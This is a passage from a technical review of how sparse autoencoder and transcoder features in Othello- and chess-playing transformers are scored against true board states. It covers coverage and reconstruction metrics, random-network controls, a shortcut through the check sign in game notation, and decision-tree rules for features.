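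To test this, Hindupur and colleagues made clusters of points in two dimensions and treated each cluster as a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate, but at most 0.5 for one that a straight line could not. A new design called SpaDE, which measures the distance from an activation to a set of stored points, reached an F1 of 1 for both clusters. In a second test, the clusters filled between 6 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the number of dimensions the cluster filled.

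A ReLU encoder could detect nearly every Othello square state well by copying the linear probes, so the flat boundary doesn't look like the obstacle. In the two-square example, the single-square features and the pair feature all have flat boundaries, so the encoder can support either dictionary, and the training loss determines which one the autoencoder learns.

A fixed $k$ could matter more, because a position has five discs after the first move and up to 64 at the end. If the network mainly represents discs and treats empty squares as the default, a TopK dictionary has too many active features early in the game or too few later. This is an extrapolation, because Hindupur and colleagues studied concepts that exclude one another, while a board combines dozens of facts at once.

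Unlike the other designs, SpaDE treats concepts as points. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws the same distinction among dictionary methods in general, some of which add up directions while others place an activation among stored landmarks. In an Othello model, a landmark might represent a whole arrangement of discs, which would make single squares harder to find.

### When the dictionary has the wrong directions

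An autoencoder could fail because its encoder computes poor values or because its decoder has learned the wrong directions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes using artificial data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. Each input had a few active concepts, and a known matrix compressed them into an activation with fewer dimensions than there were concepts. Certain combinations of concepts were left out of the training data and kept for the test. For example, the training data might include concepts 1 and 2 together and 2 and 3 together, but not 1 and 3 together.

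The benchmark was FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse description of each activation separately instead of using a trained encoder. When FISTA was given the true directions, a classifier using its output predicted a property of one concept with about 97% accuracy on the unseen combinations. This held at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts, so the problem was solvable.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then ran FISTA with the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned, but this did not meaningfully improve recovery of the concepts. They concluded that the dictionary was the main bottleneck.

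Next they used FISTA to learn the directions as well, alternating between finding descriptions and updating the dictionary. With up to 500 concepts, this method reached an accuracy of 0.92 on unseen combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With 100 concepts, 1,000 training examples raised its recovery score (1 is perfect) from about 0.5 to 0.98, while extra data did not close the gap for the autoencoders. But with 10,000 concepts, its score fell to about 0.3. With 5,000 concepts, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

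The differences were small on real language models. For Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy over eight text-classification tasks was 95.8% with the FISTA dictionary, 95.6% with a probe on the raw activations and 94.6% with a TopK autoencoder. These tasks did not hold out known combinations, so they don't test the failure seen in the artificial data.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data.

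The two-square example agrees with the finding about encoders. Once the dictionary contains the pair direction, FISTA would also use it whenever both discs are present, because a sparsity penalty of 1.41 is lower than 2, so a better encoder alone would not bring the single-square features back. But crowding, which made the artificial data difficult, may matter less in Othello, where the disc-on-square facts fit into the activation without overlap, so the low counts for single squares in Othello can't be inferred from these experiments.

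### Are single squares the right standard?

This matters only if a good dictionary should have a feature for each square. The best argument for such features is that Nanda and colleagues showed, through interventions, that Othello-GPT uses the probe directions.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) adds evidence that the model has no second copy of the board. When the researchers removed the directions that a square's probe used and trained a new probe, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is no better than guessing randomly among three states. A dictionary that reconstructs the activations well must therefore preserve the information along these directions.

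But preserving it doesn't require one feature per direction. The pair feature in the example has components along both $a$ and $b$ and rebuilds both correctly. More generally, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, question whether autoencoders find a unique and complete list of basic features. If no such list exists, a mismatch with the probes need not be an error.

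The probe directions may also be parts of a more structured representation. A linear probe's list of 192 directions does not show that "F2 is mine" and "F3 is mine" share a colour, or that F2 and F3 are neighbours.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that includes these relations. It learns a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each state (mine, yours or empty). A linear map turns the activation into a matrix $B$, and the score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

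$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c$$

The probe uses the same $f_{\text{mine}}$ for all 64 squares and the same $r_s$ for all three states of a square. It represents each square with 52 numbers and each state with two. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe.

When Lee and colleagues used a standard method to compress the linear probe to the same number of parameters, its accuracy fell to 85%, so ordinary compression doesn't explain this. The learned square vectors also reflected the board's layout. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were its neighbours on the board, well above the share for probes trained on artificial encodings. The linear probe's directions could be largely recovered from the new probe's parameters, so they may be projections of a more structured code.

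Edits based on the new probe also worked, with almost no errors even when several squares changed at once. The test was generous because the researchers searched over ten strengths for each edit on each position. The linear probe did about equally well, so the interventions can't show which description better matches how the model represents the board. Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT uses this form internally, but they ask whether some sparse autoencoder features might represent interactions between components, which a flat list of directions would not show.

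*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) raises a broader challenge to probes. A linear probe can read almost any smooth quantity from a wide enough network, even one with random weights, because the network contains so many different functions of its input. In the paper's simulation with two hidden quantities, probes on a random network became nearly perfect at a width of about 100.

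They therefore suggest also running the test in reverse, by predicting the whole activation from the known facts. If $z$ contains the facts and $\hat{x}(z)$ is the best linear prediction of the activation $x$, the score is

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

A high score means the facts account for most of the variation in the activations. In the simulation, the score was about 0.2 for wide random networks, 0.99 for a trained network with a penalty on large weights, and 0.78 for a trained network without that penalty. The ordinary probe was perfect for both trained networks. For DINOv3, a model trained on images, probes explained 88% of the variance in object positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations.

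Kutluozen and colleagues tested only vision models and name board-state probes as a future application. The reverse score gives little weight to directions with low variance, which they note a sparse autoencoder may detect better, so a low score for Othello-GPT would not show that the board directions are unimportant. They also expect edits along poorly supported directions to stop working when combined. Lee and colleagues successfully edited several squares, which is some evidence that this doesn't happen in Othello.

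The interventions show that the model's predictions of legal moves depend on the board state, so it is fair to test whether a dictionary preserves that information. They are much weaker evidence that each square state should have its own feature. Pooling features tests preservation, but leniently. A dictionary with one feature for each whole board in its training data would recover all those boards perfectly when its features were pooled, but it would not explain how the parts of a board fit together and would fail on new boards. The single-feature score is therefore still useful for measuring how the dictionary divides the board. Karvonen and colleagues used both kinds of score on hundreds of dictionaries.

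## Scoring hundreds of dictionaries against the true board

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game and scored them in two ways. The first score measures how well a single feature matches each fact about the board, as in Huben and colleagues' test. The second measures how much of the board a simple rule can recover from all the features together. The best dictionaries reached only about 0.5 on the first score, but 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello on the second.

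The Othello model was Li and colleagues' original network, and the chess model was the 8-layer Chess-GPT. The dictionaries differed in size, sparsity penalty and training method. Training a dictionary on activations from 300 million tokens took less than a day on a single GPU. Scoring it took under five minutes because a program supplied the true board states, so comparing hundreds was practical.

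### The list of facts

The basic board-state properties are the 768 piece-on-square facts for chess and the 128 disc-on-square facts for Othello. Neither list includes "this square is empty".

Chess also has a list of 140 strategic properties, which Karvonen and colleagues chose using their knowledge of the game and earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero. Twelve are single facts about the position, such as whether the player to move is in check or whether there is a pin (a piece that cannot move without exposing its king). The other 128 are whether the opponent threatens each square and whether the player to move can legally move there. Othello has no strategic list because the Othello model learned from random moves.

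### One score for single features, one for the whole dictionary

Both scores treat a feature as a switch. Let $f_i^{\max}$ be the highest value that feature $i$ takes on a large sample of activations. The feature counts as on when its value exceeds a fraction $t$ of that maximum:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[f_i(x) > t \cdot f_i^{\max}\big]$$

Karvonen and colleagues tried ten values of $t$, from 0 to 0.9. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post by the study's first author, illustrates why the threshold matters. A white knight is on f3 in 98% of the cases where chess feature 172 is active at all, and in 100% of those where it exceeds 20% of its maximum. For a black bishop on g4, the share rises from 79% with no threshold to 98% at half the maximum. A higher threshold makes a feature more reliable but also makes it miss more of the true cases.

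Coverage is the score for single features. For each property $g$ in a list $\mathcal{G}$, it takes the F1 of the best feature, then averages over the list:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_t \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

A dictionary gets a coverage of 1 only if every property has a feature that detects it perfectly.

Board reconstruction pools the features in two steps. First, on a set of 1,000 games, a program lists all the properties for which each feature has a precision of at least 0.95. A feature can be on the list for several properties, or for none. Then, on separate test games, the program predicts that a property holds if any of its listed features is on:

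$$P_g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \text{ for any feature } i \text{ listed for } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The score compares the predicted board $P(x)$ with the true board $b(x)$ and averages the F1 over all test positions:

$$\text{Rec} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}} \max_t F_1\big(P(x);\, b(x)\big)$$

If a position has ten pieces to find and the rule predicts nine, eight of them correctly, then precision is 8/9, recall is 8/10 and F1 is 0.84. Correctly leaving a square empty doesn't change the score, but predicting a piece on an empty square lowers it.

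The printed formulas allow a different threshold for every property or every position, but the text describes a single threshold for each dictionary, chosen to give the best result and usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The difference matters more for reconstruction, because choosing the best threshold for each position would require knowing the true board.

The precision rule does not require a feature to catch every case, so a feature for a group of pieces can contribute to each piece in the group. According to the post, research on human players partly motivated this choice. Chess experts remember realistic positions very well but not random arrangements of pieces, which suggests that they store familiar groups.

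Pooling features can also combine their errors. Suppose three features all fire on the same 95 true cases, and each also fires on a different five false ones. Each feature has a precision of 0.95, but the pooled rule is right 95 times and wrong 15 times, a precision of 0.86. A high reconstruction score therefore means that such errors stayed rare on new games.

### How much of the board the features recover

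The table gives Karvonen and colleagues' best scores for pieces and discs. For the first column of numbers, they trained the autoencoder on a network of the same design with random weights.

| Score | Dictionary, random network | Dictionary, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
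| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Each dictionary score is the best among many, so a game's coverage and reconstruction scores need not come from the same dictionary.

Given the argument about groups of squares, we would expect the large gap between the two scores. A feature that has no false positives but catches only 32% of the true cases has an F1 of 0.48. Karvonen and colleagues also attribute the gap to features that represent groups of squares, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3.

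This makes it hard to judge how good a dictionary is from its coverage. According to the post, even a faithful dictionary might have a coverage well below 1, and nobody knows the highest attainable score.

Reconstruction is easier to interpret. If the pooled chess predictions had a precision of 0.95, an F1 of 0.85 would mean the rule found about 77% of the pieces it should have found.

The features' Othello score of 0.95 is too high to come only from tracking who placed each disc. Garg's classifier, which uses that information but not flips, gets about 80% of squares right. Its mistakes should all be on occupied squares, which make up about half the board in an average position, so it gets nearly 40% of the discs wrong. Its F1 for discs would be only about 0.6. The features must therefore also carry information about flips, which the single-feature detectors of Huben and colleagues largely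 lacked.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude from the remaining gap to the probes that the dictionaries miss some of the network's information about the board. They may be right, but the reading rule could also cause part of the gap. Suppose one feature fires when my queen is on d2 or e2, and another fires when it is on d2 or c2. If the squares are equally common, each feature is right about d2 only half the time, so the rule discards both. Yet when both fire, the queen must be on d2. A linear probe fitted to the feature values could use that combination. Karvonen and colleagues note that other ways of recovering the board might give qualitatively different results, so 0.85 and 0.95 are better read as what this rule can recover than as all the board information in the dictionaries.

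The size of the gap also differs between the study's main table and its appendix. The main table lists the best chess scores for pieces on squares as 0.85 for reconstruction and 0.48 for coverage, while the appendix lists them as 0.67 and 0.41, with no reason given for the difference. The probe's score is 0.98 in both places, and the scores for the random network also agree. Reconstruction therefore falls short of the probe by 0.13 in the main table and 0.31 in the appendix. Coverage is lower than reconstruction in both.

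### Strategic concepts in chess

The same appendix scores the strategic properties one at a time. The last two columns below are for dictionaries trained on the random network.

| Property | Probe | Reconstruction | Coverage | Reconstruction, random network | Coverage, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
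| Castling still allowed | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Squares under threat | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Squares with legal moves | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Two like pieces can reach one square | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
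| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The linear probe's F1 is below 0.95 for 6 of the 15 kinds of property in the appendix. It is only 0.67 for pins and 0.68 for forks, so the dictionaries may be missing something that the network doesn't represent linearly, or at all. But the dictionaries score much lower than the probe, at 0.20 for pins and 0.13 for forks. Their failure is clearest for "can give check", where the probe reaches 0.93 and the pooled features 0.27. The network represents this property linearly, but few features are reliable enough for the rule to use.

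For "can give check", coverage is higher than reconstruction, while for pieces it is lower. Coverage counts features with any balance of precision and recall, but reconstruction uses only those with a precision of at least 0.95. The best single feature for "can give check" has an F1 of 0.54, but its precision may well be too low for reconstruction.

An F1 of 0.54 is also less than it seems. A detector that is always on catches every true case, and its precision equals the share $p$ of positions in which the property holds, so

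$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Always predicting that a property holds gives a score of 0.52 if the property holds in 35% of positions, and 0.93 if it holds in 87%. The random network's dictionaries get these same scores for "can give check" and "has a queen", respectively. The trained network's dictionaries score only 0.02 and 0.03 higher, so their coverage is little evidence that they have features for either concept.

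The same formula affects the main table, mostly for Othello. Each player has a disc on a given square in about a quarter of positions, so detectors that were always on would have a coverage of roughly 0.4, not far below the best dictionary's 0.52. The random network's dictionaries scored lower than that, presumably because few of their features were on most of the time. In chess, most piece-on-square facts are rare, so always-on detectors would score close to zero, and a coverage of 0.48 means more than a similar coverage in Othello.

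The best result in the table is for en passant, a pawn capture available only immediately after an enemy pawn has advanced two squares and landed beside one's own pawn. The opportunity is rare, so a detector that always fired would score close to zero, and the notation does not mark it. One feature still detects it with an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.06 for the random network.

### The perfect score for check

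Unlike en passant, check is marked in the game record with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+". Kutasov and Steinberg, in *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, tested whether the features depended on that character. They took 30 features from one dictionary that were perfect classifiers for check by Karvonen and colleagues' metrics, then deleted the plus sign from the record without changing the move. The king was still in check, but the features almost never fired.

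The model itself can tell from the position that a king is in check. When Kutasov and Steinberg cut the text off just before a plus sign, which marks check, the model predicted the sign about 97% of the time. When they deleted the sign and let the text continue, the model still gave about 60% of its probability to legal moves, compared with nearly 100% normally. They would have expected a larger drop if the model had failed to detect the check.

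The features may still represent check itself. In real game records a check nearly always has its plus sign, so a missing sign is good evidence that there is no check, and the model may have been misled about the position as a human reader might be. That would fit the drop in legal moves, but it doesn't explain why the 30 features almost completely stopped activating while much of the model's ability to respond to check survived. The project took only five days, and its authors warn of possible bugs, so I'd treat the exact figures as provisional. Still, a score of 1.00 for check doesn't prove that the dictionary has found a concept computed from the board.

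Comparing against the random network did not reveal this problem. The random network's best feature for check had an F1 of only 0.13, so the trained network's features do reflect something it learned, but that may be little more than carrying a plus sign forward a few characters to the place where the features are scored.

### Controls for shortcuts in the game record

Position in the text is the most serious shortcut for predicting where the pieces are. Early in a chess game, most pieces are still where they started, so knowing that a game is on move 4 is enough to guess most of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left pieces on their starting squares out of the scores.

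A dictionary from the first layer of Chess-GPT, where probes find very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.52 with starting squares included and 0.01 without them. By contrast, leaving out both starting and empty squares lowered the probe's score at layer 6 only from 0.99 to 0.98. Including starting squares in a study of chess features could therefore produce a respectable score for a dictionary that contains almost nothing about the board.

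A commenter on the post asked whether chess feature 172 might represent an opening, since a knight on f3 and a bishop on g4 often appear together in openings. People play the same openings repeatedly, so a feature for an opening could have high precision for many pieces at once. The layer-1 dictionary suggests that this doesn't explain most of the result, because the moves of an opening are just as available in the text at that layer. However, one layer may not be enough to recognise a sequence of moves, so the test doesn't rule out this explanation for layer 6.

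The strategic list has no equivalent of the starting-square rule. Players tend to lose queens and castling rights as the game goes on, and the game record marks castling with its own symbols. Karvonen and colleagues point to such patterns to explain why dictionaries from a random network score so well on some concepts (0.75 for castling rights, for example). For these properties, the improvement over the random network is a better guide than the score itself.

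As another control, researchers can score the network's MLP neurons exactly as they score features, to test whether a dictionary is needed at all. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* reports, from work done after its submission, that the layer-6 neurons scored surprisingly well, especially on coverage in Othello-GPT, although the dictionaries reconstructed the board better. Some of what the dictionaries appear to have separated was therefore already separate in the network. The amount of board information also rose and fell across layers in the same way for neurons, features and probes, so the scores probably reflect something real in the network.

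Another control would keep the trained network and randomise part of the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues did this for language models. They fixed either the features' directions or the encoder's weights at random starting values, or allowed the directions to move only slightly, and trained everything else. On standard tests these restricted dictionaries nearly matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for how well a few features could classify known concepts. Karvonen and colleagues' study does not include this comparison, which would show how much of the 0.85 and 0.95 depends on the autoencoder learning good directions and how much comes from picking the precise detectors out of thousands afterwards.

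### Why random language models look better than random chess models

The low scores for random networks in board games contrast with a later result on language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A separate language model wrote a short explanation of what each feature responds to, then used it to judge which words in new examples had been correctly marked as activating the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that replaced every word's usual vector with fresh random noise scored near chance.

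Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data. Words for particular concepts are rare in text, and this sparsity can survive in a network with random weights. Useful concepts in a board game need not be rare, so a random network may have less sparsity to preserve.

The two tests also measure different things, which I think explains more of the contrast. A feature that fires on a single word is easy to explain, so it gets a high interpretability score whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues found many such features in the random models. Each feature's activity was generally spread over a narrower range of words in random models than in trained ones, and the spread increased in later layers only in the trained models. A feature that recognises a character improves the board scores only if it also predicts where the pieces are.

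The strategic properties support this explanation, because they include both kinds of test within one study of one network. A Chess-GPT with random weights does well on queens and castling, which surface clues can predict, but fails on en passant, forks and pieces away from their starting squares. The random network does preserve some information about its input, since linear probes on it recover pieces with an F1 of 0.26, but the dictionaries' pooled features reach only 0.01.

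Model size may also matter. Heap and colleagues found that randomised versions of the smaller Pythia models scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Both board-game networks are small, so the clear separation in chess and Othello might not persist in a much larger network, even with exact labels.

### Where labels enter the scores

Training an autoencoder requires no labels, but computing either score does. Coverage uses the true board to choose the best feature for each property, and reconstruction uses it to decide which features stand for which pieces. With 4,096 features, 768 properties and ten thresholds, there are more than 31 million combinations. Some will look precise by accident, especially for features that fire only a few times in the 1,000 games. The separate test games protect the reconstruction score against such accidents, since a false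 match will produce wrong pieces on new boards. Even so, the procedure is not unsupervised discovery, because a researcher with the dictionary but no program for computing the board would not know which features to pool.

Neither score penalises useless features. Coverage counts only the best feature for each property, so most of a 4,096-feature dictionary could be meaningless without affecting the score. Reconstruction uses only features that are precise for at least one property on the list. Karvonen and colleagues observe that many features reflect surface properties of the text, and Kutasov and Steinberg found that almost half the features in their chess dictionary fired mainly at one kind of place in the notation, such as after a full stop or after the "x" that marks a capture. These features may help the network spell out a move, but the chess scores are measured only at the full stop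 before White's move.

That restriction also means the chess scores can't distinguish features that use relative labels (mine/yours) from features that use absolute ones (white/black). At those positions "mine" always means "white", so both kinds of feature would get the same score.

Some evidence for this comes from outside the scored positions. Karvonen and colleagues report that interpretable features usually follow the player to move. One of their examples responds to a knight on e2 when Black is to move and on e7 when White is, which they read as an enemy knight one rank in front of its own back rank. To test this across a whole dictionary, researchers could also score the features before Black's moves, once with colour labels and once with labels relative to the player to move.

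For Othello, it is less clear whether the scores can distinguish the two encodings. According to the main text, all activations come from just before White's moves, which would again make the encodings identical. According to the appendix and the post, the discs were labelled mine and yours instead of white and black, which would matter only if the scores also included Black's turns. If they did, the relative labels were essential, and they came from Nanda and colleagues' work with supervised probes. An unsupervised method tried before that work, with only black and white labels to check against, might have looked like a failure, as the first linear probes did.

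The missing "empty" labels make it hard to compare these results with the earlier counts of 9 and 33 out of 180 square states. All nine states in the first count were empty squares, which don't contribute to coverage here. Huben and colleagues also used a weaker Othello model, a smaller dictionary and a different measure. The reconstruction score of 0.95 is consistent with their result, because it allows many features to be combined to identify one disc. Coverage is closer to their measure, and its best value for Othello discs was 0.52, even among hundreds of larger dictionaries trained on a better model.

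## Reading features as rules about the game

Coverage and board reconstruction start from a list of facts and look for matching features, so they don't count features that track anything else. Researchers can also start from a feature, collect positions in which it is on, and look for a fact about the game that sets those positions apart. A dictionary could then reveal something that researchers had not probed for. They still have to choose the simple facts used in the descriptions, but a few hundred of them can combine into far more rules than anyone could write down in advance.

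### Twelve dictionaries for a smaller board

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied this approach to whole dictionaries. The model plays on a 6×6 board, has 6 layers and a width of 128, and learned from about 5.7 million games of random moves. Zhang took the model's top $k$ moves in each position with $k$ legal moves and found that 99.62% of them were legal.

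Linear probes gave the same picture as in the larger Othello-GPT. After the fifth layer they classified 98.0% of squares correctly with mine/yours labels and 75.5% with black/white labels. (Layers count from 1 here, although several of these studies count from 0.)

For each layer, Zhang trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and a transcoder in place of the MLP. Each dictionary had 8,192 features, 64 times the width of the model. Both used JumpReLU, with a separate learned threshold for each feature.

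Zhang tried TopK autoencoders in early experiments and found that fixing the number of active features badly harmed interpretability, because even simple positions early and late in the game had to activate $k$ features. With JumpReLU, about 15 features were active in simple positions and about 40 in complicated ones. Zhang gives no figures for the TopK runs, but the result fits the concern about a fixed $k$ in Othello.

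The training loss was unusual:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_0$$

The first term is the model's error in predicting the next move with the dictionary in place, and the second is the number of active features. No term rewards rebuilding the activation. All twelve dictionaries kept the model's accuracy within 0.33 percentage points of the original, and Zhang concludes that any feature without a clear description must reflect the network's own representations rather than poor training.

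A rule that describes a transcoder feature might not describe anything in the original network. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's predictions can do so with activations that differ from the original ones. A transcoder with 8,192 units that replaces a 512-unit MLP has ample capacity to learn a different way of computing legal moves.

### From a feature to a rule

To describe each feature, Zhang fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. The questions came from a list of about 700 facts that a program can compute. These covered the colour and owner of the disc on each square, the discs that had just flipped and the moves played so far, along with summaries such as the number of discs on the board, the number of legal moves and whether an edge was full. A tree could be up to ten questions deep. Zhang used F1 to measure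 how well each tree predicted whether the feature was on, and kept the shallowest tree that reached 0.99, or the best one if none did.

| Layer | Autoencoder features tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 | Transcoder features tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 617 | 35.8% | 50.2% | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 2 | 714 | 28.2% | 61.1% | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 3 | 663 | 20.7% | 63.8% | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
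| 4 | 351 | 15.4% | 63.5% | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 460 | 10.2% | 59.1% | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 6 | 4,108 | 6.8% | 43.3% | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

The share of features with a nearly perfect rule falls steadily with depth. Zhang attributes this to a shift from simple facts about the board to complex representations spread over many features. But the trend depends heavily on the cut-off. At an F1 of 0.90, the transcoder's last layer does better than the three layers before it, and the autoencoders do best in the middle of the network. The last autoencoder has 280 features with a nearly perfect rule, compared with 221 in the first, but it has over six times as many features in total.

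Pruning gives a better reason to accept the trend. Zhang removed the least active transcoder features at each layer until accuracy began to drop below about 99.5%. At the first layer, 291 features were enough, and just over half of them had a rule with an F1 above 0.99. At the last layer, 800 were enough, but only two had such a rule. So near the output, almost none of the features needed for the predictions has a highly accurate description in this vocabulary.

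These are some of the features Zhang describes:

| Rule found by the tree | Dictionary and layer | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The current move is square 32 | transcoder, 1 | 1.000 |
| Squares 22 and 27 not yet played | transcoder, 1 | 1.000 |
| At least 28 discs on the board and fewer than 3 legal moves | transcoder, 2 | 0.959 |
| Square 16 not yet played | autoencoder, 3 | 1.000 |
| All four corners filled, and three edges full | transcoder, 3 | 0.993 |
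| Square 8 holds an opponent's disc | transcoder, 5 | 0.959 |

The squares are numbered from 0 to 35, row by row. In Zhang's example game, the feature for square 16 stayed on for 26 moves and switched off when a player moved there. The value of the feature for a nearly full board grows toward the end of the game, from 0.9 at move 27 to 11.0 at move 32.

Many of the cleanest rules mention which moves have been played, not what is on the board. But on any square outside the centre, "not yet played" and "empty" mean the same thing, because discs never leave the board. So although Zhang calls these features sequence trackers, they need not mean that the network keeps a record of moves separate from the board state. The vocabulary has no entry for an empty square. A tree needs two tests to express it (no black disc, no white disc) but only one to express that nobody has played there, and Zhang's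 procedure prefers the shorter tree. The feature for square 16 is therefore just as well described as an empty-square detector, like all nine successes in Huben and colleagues' first test.

Features for the current move concern history, because the board alone doesn't show which disc was played last. They are also the easiest to get, since the current move is the model's latest input. Heap and colleagues found that dictionaries for language models with random weights also contain many features for single words. Fitting the same trees to an Othello network with random weights would show how much of the 58.1% at the first layer depends on what the model has learned.

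The only rule in the table about who owns a disc comes from the fifth layer. Zhang calls it a rare example at that depth, because 74% of the layer's interpretable features need trees with five to ten questions. Most of the layer's features without a rule seem to help work out which discs flip and in which direction. Zhang also changed the values of some named features during play, and the predicted moves shifted as expected from the rules.

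### How far to trust the scores

A tree can score well because of how the positions were sampled. Zhang fitted the trees to equal numbers of positions with the feature on and off, although most features are off most of the time. Suppose a feature is on in 1% of positions, and a tree correctly identifies 99% of these but also wrongly predicts "on" in 1% of the others. Its F1 is 0.99 on a balanced sample. In ordinary play, about half of its "on" predictions would be wrong, and its F1 would be 0.66. If Zhang's validation positions were also balanced, as the description suggests, an F1 above 0.99 overstates how well the trees predict rare features in ordinary play.

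Kutasov and Steinberg had the same problem with chess. Many of their features fired only when the king was in check, but stayed off for many other checks. Because check is rare, a comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen positions would include hardly any of the checks a feature missed. "The king is in check" would then look like an excellent description of the feature, even though the feature is much narrower.

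Another risk is that an irrelevant fact can match a feature by chance when the sample is very small. Zhang tested any feature that was on in at least three positions and off in at least three. An irrelevant fact that holds half the time separates three positions from three others with a probability of 1 in 32. Among 700 such facts, about 22 would do so by chance.

To find out why some features had no good rule, Zhang also fitted random forests, which combine the votes of 100 trees. A forest can express more complicated rules but is too large to read. For 13.1% of transcoder features and 20.0% of autoencoder features, neither the single tree nor the forest reached an F1 above 0.9. Because the more powerful classifier rarely helped, Zhang concludes that the vocabulary is the main obstacle.

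These shares may be too low. In the comparison with forests, at least 70.3% of autoencoder features have a single tree with an F1 above 0.9. In the layer-by-layer results, only 49.8% do, and Zhang doesn't explain the difference. The test also can't distinguish a feature that tracks an unlisted fact from one that tracks nothing in particular. The unexplained features are the most likely to contain something new, but the method can only mark them for someone to inspect.

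### Rules for neurons, without a dictionary

Individual neurons can also encode rules like these, so a dictionary may not be needed to find them. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues studied the MLP neurons of the original Othello-GPT in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024). The board has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, about 17 for each playable square. They found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for a single square with an F1 above 0.99, measured on 60,000 positions. One such neuron might fire whenever G1 is legal along any of three particular lines. In the fifth to seventh layers, such neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns.

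Lin and colleagues also traced a rule for updating the board. One neuron in the second layer fires when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is only roughly right, because the neuron also fires when B4 or C4 belongs to the player to move, and later layers have to correct the mistake. The same rule does not appear for other parts of the board. Their best guess was that the network relies on many local rules that together usually give the right answer, rather than a compact algorithm for the board.

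A commenter objected that a compact algorithm might look exactly like this once a network runs all its steps in parallel. If a short program could generate the whole list of local checks, the list would still be an algorithm. The 1,036 patterns do all follow from one sentence of the rules of Othello. The rule for A4 is better evidence for Lin and colleagues' view, because a uniform algorithm should have counterparts to it elsewhere on the board. Settling the question requires comparing the rules with one another, not just describing units one at a time.

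*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, by Singh and four colleagues, automated the search and was the template for Zhang's method. They fitted trees at most four questions deep to every neuron, using 320 facts: the state of each square, the last move and the discs it had flipped. In the sixth layer, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had a tree that predicted over 70% of the variance in the neuron's value ($R^2$ above 0.7). Trees did better than a weighted sum of the same facts, as one would expect if neurons respond to conjunctions such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine".

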